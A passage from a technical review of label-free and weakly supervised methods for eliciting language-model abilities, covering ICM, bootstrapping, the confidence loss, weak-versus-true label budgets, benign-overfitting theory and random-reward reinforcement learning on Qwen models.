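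The current version uses Claude 4 Sonnet instead for both the reward model and the assistant, and its reward-model results are less favourable. Given 5,000 unlabelled comparisons, the ICM reward model averaged 0.79 on RewardBench, about 6% better than a model trained on 512 human labels but worse than one trained on 5,000. The advantage of the model trained on 5,000 human labels came from two hard parts of the benchmark, one on chat and one on mathematics, where it reached 0.66 and most of the other reward models were close to guessing. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM did slightly better than even 5,000 human labels.

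### Which parts of the method matter?

ICM combines random examples, repeated relabelling, consistency rules and a search for predictable labels. Shrivastava and colleagues tested which of these parts matter by building simpler methods from them that don't explicitly score mutual predictability.

They relied mainly on bootstrapping, in which the model's predictions become the examples in its next prompt. They started with zero-shot predictions on part of the training set. They put eight of these in a prompt, half labelled "True" and half "False", and used that prompt to label a new batch. Then they put 128 of the newly labelled examples in a final prompt for the test. In the fine-tuning version, the final prompt had 32 examples, and the model trained on the labels it produced with that prompt, one batch at a time.

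The method also included a repair step after each round. For each pair of replies in Alpaca, this step marked the claim with the higher score "True" and the opposite claim "False". For each GSM8K problem, it took the solution that the model rated most likely to be correct. If the model gave that solution a better than even chance of being correct, the step marked it "True", along with any other solution with the same final answer, and marked the rest "False".

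Bootstrapping with this repair step recovered 83% to 100% of the gap between a zero-shot prompt and a long prompt of true labels. With fine-tuning, it recovered 91% to 99% of the gap between the untrained model and one trained on true labels. If true labels add 30 points to the untrained model's accuracy, self-labelling would leave 0.3 to 2.7 points for a supervisor to add. These figures are for training sets of about 2,000 examples, and the gap widens with larger ones. Prompts with random labels recovered 53% to 93% of the prompting gap.

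The repair step accounts for a surprising amount of this. Without any bootstrapping, fine-tuning on zero-shot predictions that Shrivastava and colleagues had made consistent almost matched fine-tuning on true labels on Alpaca and GSM8K, but not on TruthfulQA. They also tried keeping only the most confident predictions from each round, to imitate how ICM starts with easy examples. This helped on TruthfulQA after one round but made little difference after two.

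A simple calculation shows why consistency is so effective. Suppose the model scores each solution, and the scores of right and wrong solutions follow two bell curves of the same width, with centres one standard deviation apart. Judging solutions one at a time with the best possible cutoff gives 69% accuracy. If each problem has one right and one wrong solution, picking the one with the higher score gives 76%. The advantage is larger if the model is biased towards "True", since picking the higher score cancels the bias. The extra accuracy comes from using the fact that the solutions form pairs, not from any added knowledge of mathematics.

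The experiments show that the compute-heavy search is mostly unnecessary on these datasets, but they don't rule out a role for mutual predictability. Bootstrapping chooses each label in view of earlier labels, so it probably makes the labels more mutually predictable without measuring this. In the comments on Wen and colleagues' announcement, a researcher who supervised follow-up experiments said they were "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing". Another commenter, who was replicating the work, thought that consistency and naming the concept in each prompt, such as "truthfulness" or "helpfulness", mattered much more.

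The version of ICM that Wen and colleagues designed for large datasets suggests the same conclusion. It starts with the model's own predictions and makes them consistent by resolving conflicts in favour of the most confident prediction in each group. It then splits the data into parts, trains on all but one, relabels the part left out, and repeats. This is very close to bootstrapping with a repair step and doesn't use an annealing search.

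The search is also slow. Wen and colleagues report that ICM needs two to four iterations per example. But Shrivastava and colleagues point out that each iteration recalculates the mutual predictability of every label assigned so far, so the total work grows with the square of the dataset's size. Labelling 256 examples takes at least 33,000 runs of the model, and labelling 1,000 takes about half a million. Using Llama 3.1 70B on four high-end GPUs, Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours to label 256 examples. Bootstrapping with prompts that grew to 128 examples labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes, and stopping at 32-example prompts took only a few minutes.

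### Trouble reproducing ICM

Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reproduce the original results with the published code, but failed on both datasets they tested. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then dropped to about 46% before the search had finished a batch of 256. On the author-gender task, accuracy peaked at about 65% and gradually fell to about 60%. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings matched the paper's, and other researchers described similar problems.

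Stopping the search at its peak would have hidden the failure, but finding the peak requires true labels, so a method that works only when stopped there is not a label-free baseline.

There is evidence on the other side. Wen and colleagues were suspicious of their own results, so they repeated the runs with the true labels deleted from the data file. One of them also replicated the findings on a Claude base model with separate code. An outside team, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, ran ICM on moral judgments with four open models in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. On about 2,000 everyday statements, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate with every model. On a second benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 65% to 86% on commonsense morality, but only from 52% to 60% on judging which of two events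 was more pleasant.

These results suggest that ICM can work outside its original code. They are weaker evidence of how much the search adds, because Alizadeh and colleagues compared ICM mainly with zero-shot prompts and chat models, not with random labels or bootstrapping. Their social bias test, which measures whether models affirm human rights for 213 social groups, is weaker still. ICM failed on 4.1% of the statements, compared with 12.0% for the base models. But the right answer is always to affirm, so a model that labelled every statement "True" would get a perfect score, and mutual predictability rewards giving every example the same label.

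The original prompts contained a stray space, and Shrivastava and colleagues could not rerun ICM with a corrected prompt, so the space may account for some of bootstrapping's apparent advantage over ICM. It doesn't affect the recovery figures for bootstrapping, which compare bootstrapping with true labels under the same prompt.

### Why should coherent labels be correct?

A theory published in 2026 tries to explain why labels that fit together tend to be right. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability under the model:

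coherence = Σ log₂ p(answer n | answers 1 to n − 1)

It differs from mutual predictability in that each answer depends only on the ones before it, not on all the others.

In one of their examples, a model assigns probability 0.3 to a person putting mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and 0.175 to the person putting mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. Considered separately, mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries each have probability 0.35, compared with 0.30 for mayonnaise on either food. A model that answers one question at a time will therefore choose mustard and ketchup, even though mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers. Zero-shot labelling chooses each answer separately in this way, while methods like ICM aim for the most coherent set.

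Coherence also measures simplicity. A set of answers with a coherence of −20 takes about 20 bits to write down in a code based on the model's probabilities. Qiu and colleagues use this to adapt a standard result from learning theory. Take any set of answers that needs B bits, and check it against N true labels chosen at random. With probability 1 − δ, its accuracy on those N questions differs from its accuracy on all the questions by at most

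√((2B + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

With 1,000 true labels and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 15 percentage points for answers that need 20 bits and 32 points for answers that need 100 bits. Simple answers that do well on the checked questions are therefore less likely to have done so by luck.

The bound needs true labels, so it can't explain why ICM works without any. To explain that, Qiu and colleagues conjecture, with an informal argument, that a pretrained model's probabilities already carry the information in its training data. If so, the supervision in "unsupervised" methods comes from pretraining. They also prove that a prior close to the true distribution gives the best worst-case guarantee of this type, and a pretrained model is the best practical substitute for such a prior. They stress that this is weaker than showing that coherence beats other kinds of regularization (penalties that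 keep a model from fitting noise), and they have not run that comparison.

Their experiments fit the idea that coherence brings out existing ability. They repeatedly replaced a small Llama model's answers to 100 GSM8K problems with new ones, using its other answers as examples. Over 100 runs, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. Meta reports 44.4% for the same model with Meta's own prompts, so the gain is within the model's existing ability. The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round requires an answer key. In preliminary runs, some searches settled on narrow sets of coherent but poor answers, which resembles the collapse on Alpaca. The theory allows for this, because a mistaken set of beliefs can also be coherent to a model.

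### What people still supply

Self-labelling needs no answer key, but it does depend on several kinds of human input:

- A task description. The prompt says that the labels are about truth, or about which reply is more helpful. Wen and colleagues accept that ICM doesn't remove the need for this, since the method gives people little other control over what the model learns.
- Candidate answers. In GSM8K, the model judges solutions that researchers have already collected, several for each problem. It doesn't have to produce a correct one.
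- Consistency rules. Somebody has to know which answers compete with each other and in what way. Many real tasks have only one answer to check, such as a single piece of code.
- Balanced classes. Shrivastava and colleagues fill their prompts with equal numbers of "True" and "False" examples, which suits datasets where about half the answers are right.
- Questions with definite answers. Every example in these datasets is right or wrong by some agreed standard.

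Canavan and colleagues tested what happens when some of these conditions fail. In one test, models had to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones, but 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe. Bootstrapping and the other label-free methods all scored 0.75 or lower in AUROC, where random guessing scores 0.5. In another test, the researchers mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no correct label. The methods labelled the opinions about as confidently as the mathematics.

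None of these inputs reveals which particular answers are correct, so self-labelling still counts as label-free. But they affect how to match the student and the baseline. If a consistency rule cleans up the model's own labels, researchers should apply the same rule to the weak supervisor's labels before training the student. Otherwise, the baseline has an advantage unrelated to who did the labelling, and net recovery comes out too low.

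### The confidence loss as partial self-labelling

The best-known improvement to weak-to-strong training already contains self-labelling. Burns and colleagues added a term, the confidence loss, that rewards the student for trusting its own predictions. For each example, the student minimizes

(1 − w) × CE(student's prediction, weak label) + w × CE(student's prediction, student's own label)

CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far a predicted probability is from a target. The student's own label is its current prediction rounded to 0 or 1, with the cutoff set so that half of each batch gets a 1. This builds in the assumption of balanced classes. Over the first fifth of training, the weight w rises steadily from zero to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

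Because of the way cross-entropy works, the two terms are equivalent to training on one blended target:

target = (1 − w) × weak label + w × student's own label

Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 30% chance of being correct, and the student rounds its own prediction to 1. In plain training, the target is 0.3. With a weight w of 0.75 on the student's own label, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825, so the student learns to be confident that the answer is correct. For the largest students, w passes 0.5 about 13% of the way through training. After that, the target is closer to the student's own label than to the opposite one, whatever the supervisor's answer. The weak labels can still matter, because they shape the student's first predictions and continue to influence later ones.

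The confidence loss helped most when the gap between the models was widest, raising median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than plain training when the student was small. Students trained with it also copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. When the gap was large, stopping training at the best point, chosen using true labels, would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points with plain training but only about 5 with the confidence loss. Students trained with the confidence loss therefore spent less of their late training learning the supervisor's errors.

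EleutherAI found much weaker evidence for the method. With Llama 3 8B as the student and w at 0.5, the confidence loss beat plain training on 16 of 21 datasets. If the two were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time. But tests that accounted for the size of the differences were not significant (p = 0.135 for the mean and 0.079 for the median), which suggests that some of the losses were large compared with the wins. EleutherAI also estimated that its models were in the size range where Burns and colleagues had seen little effect. The replication is therefore a poor test of the jump from 25% to 80%, which involved a much larger student.

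EleutherAI also tried a purer form of self-labelling. It had the trained student relabel its own training data, trained a fresh copy of the strong model on the new labels, then repeated the process. Performance didn't consistently improve, presumably because the student had already learned what it could from its own predictions in the first round.

To find out how much of the rise to 80% depended on the supervisor, researchers would need to keep the confidence loss and remove the weak labels. Shuffling the weak labels is the obvious way to do this, but it could make the baseline too easy to beat. Without a prompt or any useful labels, the student would have no way to tell which task it was meant to do, and the confidence loss would strengthen whatever arbitrary division it started with. A fairer control would replace the weak labels with the strong model's own, produced by bootstrapping from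 a prompt that describes the task:

| Labels | Plain training | With the confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| From the weak supervisor | PGR about 25% | PGR nearly 80% |
| From the strong model itself | Needed | Needed |

Every cell would need the same training inputs, schedule for w and cutoff. If self-labelling with the confidence loss reached a PGR of 75%, the weakly supervised student's net recovery would be about 0.05/0.25, or 0.20. If self-labelling reached only 25%, the student's net recovery would be about 0.55/0.75, or 0.73.

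## When do outside labels add what the model cannot supply?

On GSM8K, a model trained on its own labels scored about one point below a model trained on true labels, so a supervisor could add almost nothing. But GSM8K suits self-labelling unusually well. The model already has a concept of correct arithmetic, the prompt specifies that concept, and every solution is either right or wrong. Outside labels can add much more on tasks without these advantages.

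### Choosing the concept

Wen and colleagues designed one task so that self-labelling would fail. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems and kept the pairs in which only one poem mentioned the word "sun". They always treated that poem as the preferred one, to match an imagined reader who likes poems about the sun. The prompt asked Llama 70B only which poem was better. ICM, which searches for labels that predict one another, did no better than guessing.

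The model can presumably detect the word "sun", but nothing it has learned indicates that the word matters. Labels that rank poems by their imagery would be just as coherent, and closer to what the model has learned about good poetry. The theory of Qiu and colleagues relies on the model's prior knowledge, which does not include a stranger's private taste.

A few labels would solve the problem. Suppose the model could rank the poems by any of 1,024 features, and unrelated features agree on half of the pairs. Each correct label then rules out about half of the remaining wrong features. After ten labels, about one wrong feature is left on average. After 20, the chance that any is left is about one in a thousand. The model learns nothing new about poetry from these labels, but it needs them to choose the right feature.

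Even a poor supervisor can indicate which of two distinctions a model should use. Suppose a model could sort 400 political statements by factual accuracy or by political leaning, and the two sortings differ on 200 of them. If a supervisor is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated to politics, their labels will match accuracy on about 120 of those 200 statements. More than 99% of the time, the labels will match accuracy better than leaning. But if the supervisor tends to believe their own party, the labels may match leaning better, and the model may learn to sort by leaning instead.

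*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses a similar process mathematically, for a network trained by gradient descent. Labels from a weak model that knows only one task bring out the strong model's feature for that task, while the strong model keeps its knowledge of other tasks. In this analysis, the limit on how closely the strong model's feature can match the correct one depends partly on the weak model's errors.

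Writing a description often takes less work than labelling examples. "Prefer poems that mention the sun" would probably have been enough for the poem task. Wen and colleagues similarly suggest, for alignment, having people write the principles and using ICM to label which of two replies follows them better. Labels are more useful when people can't put what they want into words, or when the model doesn't follow the description.

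### Stress tests for label-free methods

Canavan and colleagues found that models often don't act on the words in a prompt. They compared prompts and probes on datasets with three kinds of difficulty, using Llama 3.1 base models. Most of the methods used only unlabelled examples, but they trained an easy-to-hard probe on correctly labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. They hoped that what it learned about truth would carry over to harder subjects.

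The first difficulty was a distracting feature. Each GSM8K problem came with one right and one wrong solution, and the model had to pick the right one. In one version, the prompt also attributed one of the two answers, chosen at random, to a professor. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. For most methods, accuracy changed by less than 5 points when one solution had extra punctuation, and by less than 2 when its tense was changed. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion lowered accuracy more because it was more salient to the model.

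On LIAR, a set of fact-checked political statements, all the methods tracked political leaning when the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, all except ensembles of PCA probes still matched political leaning better than factual correctness. For a set of online comments, the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, but every method except bootstrapping produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better.

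The easy-to-hard probe failed on LIAR even though all its labels were correct. Those labels were for comparisons of numbers, which have no political slant, so they couldn't show whether the probe was also sensitive to politics. Even a few dozen roughly accurate labels for the political statements might have been more useful.

The second difficulty was an unbalanced training set. CCS normalizes the "True" and "False" versions of the examples separately. If every solution in the training set is wrong, every "True" version is a false statement, so this step should remove the signal the probe needs. Surprisingly, CCS did about as well or better on GSM8K when all the training solutions were wrong, but significantly worse when they were all correct.

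The methods did worse on the computer commands from the previous section, which GPT-4o mini had written either to do an honest task or to download and run dummy malware. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 with the 70B model but 0.67 with the 8B model. Labelling the all-safe training set would not have helped, because every label would have been the same, whereas the number comparisons included both true and false statements.

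The third difficulty was the mixture of mathematics and political opinions. Since the opinions have no correct label, a good method would give them scores near the middle. Canavan and colleagues measured this with

relative confidence = ½Var(M) / (½Var(M) + ½Var(P) + ¼(difference in means)²)

where M stands for the scores on mathematics and P for the scores on politics. The result is 0.5 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution, and it approaches 1 as the political scores cluster around the average mathematics score. Every label-free and easy-to-hard method scored below 0.6. If the two averages are equal, a result of 0.6 means that the political scores are still 82% as spread out as the mathematical ones.

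In a blog post on the study, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues report that bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. A supervised probe did much better, but the researchers had trained it to give opinions a score of 0.5, which required someone to label the questions that had no answer.

| Method | Outside labels | Best result | Clearest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
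| Zero-shot and random-label prompts | None | No clear advantage on any test | Matched political leaning better than the facts |
| Bootstrapping | None | Least distracted by toxicity | Marked all liberal opinions as correct |
| CCS | Only to choose the sign | Coped with a GSM8K training set of wrong solutions | Separated mathematics from politics instead of right from wrong |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Number comparisons | 0.87 on computer commands with the 70B model | 0.67 on the same task with the 8B model |
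| Supervised probe | True labels for the task | Gave opinions intermediate scores | Needs labels that may not exist for real problems |

No technique, including new ones that combined several probes or mixed CCS with easy-to-hard training, was reliable on any of the three difficulties. The results are strong evidence that label-free baselines can do badly on realistic data. They are weaker evidence that weak supervision would do better, because the study tested no weak supervisor and no fine-tuning, and a human grader might also trust the professor.

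Canavan and colleagues also warn that these failures could go unnoticed. People would use label-free methods where they have no true labels, so they might not realize that a model was sorting statements by party. A small set of trusted labels would therefore be valuable for checking a method, even if nobody trained on it.

### Can labels teach something new?

Self-labelling nearly matched true labels on small training sets but fell behind on larger ones. When Shrivastava and colleagues went from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on true labels gained roughly 10 points. Self-labelling did not improve in most cases, and some runs fell to 50–55% within one or two passes through the data.

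The collapses happened when the model kept relabelling the data during training. Labelling everything once at the start prevented them, but the larger dataset still did not improve bootstrapping. This is roughly what one would expect, since more unlabelled problems give a model more chances to apply the rule it already has, but no information about where the rule is wrong.

How much a supervisor can add therefore depends on the size of the dataset. In Wen and colleagues' GSM8K experiment, ICM was only 1.1 points behind true labels. If true labels gained another 10 points with a larger dataset and ICM gained nothing, the gap would be about 11 points. This is only a projection, since Shrivastava and colleagues did not run ICM on the larger datasets.

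They think the model probably learned something new in the larger runs. That is plausible, but the extra labels may also have elicited ability the model already had, which can take many labels, as Mallen and Belrose found with Llama 3 8B. Net recovery is the same either way, but the distinction matters for predicting how many labels stronger models will need. Stronger models may need fewer labels to show what they already know, but could still need many to learn something new.

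The extra labels in this experiment were true. The same 30,000 labels from a weak supervisor might not add 10 points, because a longer run also gives the student more opportunity to learn the supervisor's mistakes.

Wen and colleagues' experiment with Claude 4 Sonnet is closer to ordinary practice. They trained two assistants by reinforcement learning for 250,000 episodes each, one using a reward model trained on ICM labels and the other using one trained on Anthropic's human labels. They then scored the assistants' replies with the reward model for Claude 4 Opus. The two assistants were about equal on average, but the one trained with human labels did better on mathematics and coding, and the ICM-trained one did better on chat and safety. Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were of higher quality for mathematics and coding, which would mean that human labels added the most where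 people could check the answers.

### Many weak labels or a few good ones?

A supervisor with limited time can label many examples quickly or a few carefully. Mallen and Belrose studied this choice using an invented currency, in which they priced a true label at $1 and a weak label from Qwen1.5 0.5B at $0.10. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the weak labels, then on the true labels, and looked for the best mixture at each budget. The table shows average accuracy on three commonsense and reading tasks.

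| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

The best use of $17 was to buy about 170 weak labels, while $257 was best split about evenly between roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 true ones. Weak labels are right often enough to improve the model at first. Once it has learned most of what it can from them, another dollar helps more if spent on true labels. Mixing was less useful when a supervisor with 4 billion parameters supplied better weak labels, because the student did well on those alone.

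The balance between weak and true labels also shifts with the size of the student. On a version of the MMLU exam with two possible answers, GPT-4o-mini reached 92% after training on just ten true labels. Mallen and Belrose found no budget at which weak labels with 70.2% accuracy were worth buying for this model. GPT-4o-mini had already had a lot of post-training, so size may not fully explain this. Still, the result suggests that people supervising a strong model should check ten pieces of code thoroughly before they skim a hundred. That assumes they can produce a good label if they spend enough, which may not be true of superhuman work.

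Which examples are checked may also matter. In one version, Mallen and Belrose bought true labels for the examples on which the weakly trained student was least certain. At $257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, though accuracy varied almost as much between random seeds. *Trust Functions* (2026) instead starts from the weak labels and tries to work out which to trust.

Mallen and Belrose regard all of this as elicitation. After training on a few dozen or a few hundred questions, their models improved on new questions about unrelated topics, and a label for one question can't contain the answer to another. Their experiment compares weak labels with true ones, but it doesn't show how well the student would have done without either. The closest thing to a baseline is a few-shot prompt with weak labels, which scored 58%. They did not test random labels or self-labelling.

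### Labels that are barely better than guessing

Labels that are nearly useless individually can be informative together. On a balanced question with two possible answers, a label that is right with probability ½ + e carries about 2.9e² bits of information when e is small. A label with 60% accuracy carries about 0.029 bits, and one with 51% accuracy carries about 0.00029. If the mistakes are independent, a hundred labels with 51% accuracy carry about as much information as one with 60% accuracy, and about 3,500 carry as much as one true label. For random labels e is zero, so they carry no information, however many there are.

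A weak model applies the same flawed rule to every question, so its mistakes are not independent. This makes it less obvious that a student could learn the right rule from a nearly useless teacher. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) proves that this can happen in a simplified setting.

Their teacher and student are both linear classifiers with far more features than training examples. One direction in the space of features determines the true label. It stands out more among the student's features than among the teacher's, as if the student had been better pretrained. The proof follows three steps:

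1. The teacher learns from n true labels. It picks up a little of the true direction but much more of the irrelevant features, so its accuracy approaches 50% as n grows.
2. The teacher labels a larger set of examples.
3. The student learns a rule that fits all of these labels exactly, including the wrong ones. Because the true direction stands out in its features, training strengthens the small trace of it in the labels more than it strengthens the irrelevant features.

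Benign overfitting is the name for what happens in the third step when it succeeds. The student reproduces every mistake in its training data but still does well on new examples. Its accuracy on new examples is

½ + arctan(λ)/π

where λ is the strength of the true direction in its predictions divided by the strength of everything else. A teacher with a λ of 0.03 is 51% accurate, and a student with a λ of 6 is about 95% accurate.

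Whether the student succeeds depends on the number of weak labels. In one setting the theorem covers, with about n^1.9 features, the student approaches perfect accuracy if the number of weak labels grows like n^1.2. If it grows like n^1.05, the student ends up at chance accuracy, like its teacher. In simulations with n = 50, accuracy rose gradually with the number of labels instead of jumping.

This is the clearest theoretical case for a supervisor adding something that the student can't supply. In the same setting, PCA can't find the right direction from unlabelled data, and a model can't improve by learning from a copy of itself with the same features. With these as the label-free baselines, the baselines stay near 50% while the weakly supervised student approaches the ceiling, so net recovery approaches 1. Truly random labels would leave the student at 50% regardless of their number, because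 they contain no information about the true direction.

Wu and Sahai also made sure that the student could represent the teacher's rule perfectly. Otherwise the result would be much easier to get, since mistakes that a student can't represent tend to average out. But their setting is far from a language model, with normally distributed features, linear classifiers, and a theorem about what happens as the datasets grow without limit. They also expect the student to start imitating its teacher once there are many more weak labels than features.

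A different theorem suggests that near-chance supervision will rarely work so well. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that

|student's error − supervisor's error| ≤ C × √(disagreement between them)

where C is a constant and the errors and disagreement are averages of KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of predicted probabilities. A student can be much better than its supervisor only if it disagrees with it a lot, yet training on the supervisor's labels rewards agreement. In their experiments with small GPT-2 and Pythia models, better supervisors produced better students.

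The two theorems are compatible. If a teacher is 51% accurate and its student is 95% accurate, they must disagree on at least 44% of new questions. Wu and Sahai's student disagrees that often on new questions while agreeing with every training label, but a fine-tuned language model might not do both.

Near-chance labels are also hard to tell from random ones. Researchers would need to check about 10,000 labels to distinguish 51% accuracy from 50% with reasonable confidence. They could test more directly whether the weak labels contain something a student can use by comparing a student trained on them with one trained on the same number of shuffled labels.

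### When human labels make things worse

Wen and colleagues' author-gender task shows how little a human supervisor can add when the model is better at the task. Each example pairs a blog post by a man with one by a woman, and the model has to pick the man's post. Wen and colleagues used the task to study, rather than improve, a capability that models already have and people mostly lack.

Five people labelled 48 training examples with 53.8% accuracy and 100 test examples with 60% accuracy. Prompts with their labels did much worse than ICM, which reached about 80%, the same as prompts with true labels. Prompts with GPT-4o's labels reached 77%.

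ICM's 20-point lead over people is weaker evidence than it seems that self-labelling brought out an ability human supervision had hidden. Shrivastava and colleagues later measured a zero-shot score of about 75%, up from 65%, so a prompt with no examples could produce most of that lead. In their tests, one round of bootstrapping matched prompts with true labels, which reached about 78%.

The human labels may have done harm because they were almost random. With 48 labels, 53.8% is well within the range that guessing would produce. Random-label prompts did worse than a zero-shot prompt on this task, so nearly random labels probably would too. Wen and colleagues did not include a random-label prompt, which would have tested this explanation.

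The comparison is also a poor test of human supervision in general, because forty-eight labels at this accuracy contain about a fifth of a bit of information in total. Thousands of such labels might help, as in Wu and Sahai's theorem, if the annotators really are slightly better than chance and don't all rely on the same stereotypes.

The choice of baseline can change the conclusion on this task. Suppose a student trained on human labels scored 70%. With the supervisor at 60% and the ceiling at 78%, PGR would be 10/18, or 0.56, which looks like a moderate success. But net recovery above the 75% zero-shot prompt would be −5/3, or about −1.7, because training on the human labels would have lowered the model's score by 5 points.

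## Are random rewards a sound control in reinforcement learning?

Nearly random labels probably did harm in the author-gender task, but in reinforcement learning, completely random rewards have raised one model's measured accuracy by more than 20 points. Random rewards could serve as a control, because a gain that they also produce can't be attributed to the supervisor. The control is sound only if random rewards remove the information about correctness and leave the rest of training unchanged. Researchers still disagree about why random rewards help.

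### How GRPO uses rewards

Fine-tuning on labels shows the model which answer to give. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers and a program checks them. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the final answer with an answer key. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A popular training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), repeats four steps:

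1. Sample a group of answers to the same question, often 16.
2. Give each answer its reward.
3. Calculate each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Change the parameters so that tokens in answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and tokens in answers with a negative advantage become less likely.

If one answer in a group of four is right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58, so the four advantages add up to zero. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

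Now replace the checker with a coin flip. The advantage no longer depends on the answer, so it averages zero for right and wrong answers alike. If g is the change in parameters that would make an answer more likely, the expected update is

E[advantage × g] = E[advantage] × E[g] = 0

The first equality holds because the coin flip is independent of the answer. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Spurious Rewards* that when a model is good, most of the answers that random rewards penalize are correct, as are most of the answers they reward. The correctness of the rewarded answers therefore doesn't explain why random rewards would help such a model.

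Even if the updates from random rewards average to zero, each one still moves the model, and hundreds of them can leave it far from where it started. Two runs with different random rewards can finish with very different scores, so a single run is a poor control.

### How clipping could favour common answers

The zero average also depends on a detail of the algorithm. GRPO often makes several updates with the same batch of answers, and it clips those updates to keep the model close to the version that wrote the answers. For each token, it divides the current probability by the probability at the time of writing. It then maximizes

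min(ratio × advantage, clipped ratio × advantage)

where the clipped ratio can't leave a fixed range, which was 0.8 to 1.2 in the main experiments on random rewards. Once a token's ratio is above 1.2, a positive advantage no longer pushes it up, but a negative one still pushes it down. Below 0.8, only the upward push remains. Inside the range, random pushes cancel on average. Outside it, they all point back towards the range.

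Shao and colleagues conjecture that clipping favors tokens that are already likely. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches its limit at 0.024. Rare tokens therefore have little room to rise, and over many updates the model may concentrate on the approach it already used most often. If that approach is also its most accurate one, accuracy will rise even though the rewards are random.

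### What random rewards did for Qwen

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with extra mathematical pretraining, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. The model scored 49.4% before training. The table shows how much it gained after 300 steps with different rewards.

| Reward | What earns it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| True | Matching the correct answer | 29.1 |
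| Majority vote | Matching the commonest of 64 answers from the untrained model | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Matching a wrong answer that won the majority vote | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Putting an answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced 74% of the gain from true rewards. A study that compared true rewards only with the starting model would attribute 29.1 points to the answer key. True rewards scored 7.7 points higher than random rewards and 2.0 points higher than majority voting, which doesn't use the answer key either. The 2.0-point difference is too small to measure on a test of 500 questions, where each score has a standard error of about two points.

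The researchers needed true answers to find the questions on which the majority was wrong, so the incorrect reward is not a label-free baseline. Its labels can also be correct by mistake. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic rewards, describes a study that built labels from model answers that had been marked wrong. In that study, 16.4% of the labels were correct, because the answer key was incomplete or the checker failed to recognize an equivalent answer.

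The result did not carry over well to other models. Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight more. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models clearly improved with every reward except the random one. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly did not improve, or got worse, when the reward had little to do with correctness.

Random rewards also helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B less on newer questions. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, the model gained 10.2 points from random rewards and 15.3 from true ones. On the 2025 contest, whose questions are newer than the model's training data, true rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

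### Clipping and code

Shao and colleagues looked for a common behaviour that training could have amplified, and found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers. It had no way to run the code, so it made up the output. It still got 60.9% of the answers with code right, compared with 28.0% of those without. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

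If the two accuracies had stayed the same, that shift would have added about 10 points, or roughly half of the gain. When the researchers tested this directly by forcing every answer to begin with a sentence proposing to use Python, accuracy rose by 15.0 points with no training. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by 21.6 points, which helps explain why amplifying common behaviour does not help some models.

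Code doesn't fully explain the gains. Shao and colleagues also withheld rewards from any answer that contained the word "python". The format reward then stopped helping, but the incorrect reward still produced its full gain on MATH-500.

The evidence that clipping caused the amplification is mixed. Without clipping, Shao and colleagues saw no reliable improvement from random rewards over 650 steps. But two of their three ways of avoiding clipping changed the batch sizes, which also cut the number of updates to an eighth. The third removed clipping from the code, and those runs were very unstable, with some happening to reach high accuracy.

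Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, used nearly the same settings and found the reverse, that accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They calculated that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

That ratio doesn't settle the question, because it compares only typical sizes. Under random rewards, the ordinary part changes direction from one update to the next, while a bias from clipping would keep the same direction, so a small bias can have the larger total effect over thousands of updates. The runs without clipping are better evidence because they show that clipping isn't necessary for a gain, although it may still have contributed to the gains that Shao and colleagues observed.

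Chen and colleagues also ruled out a simpler explanation, that the gains come entirely from the model growing more confident. Its outputs became more predictable during training with clipping and more varied without it, but some runs of each kind improved.

### Did the model remember the answers?

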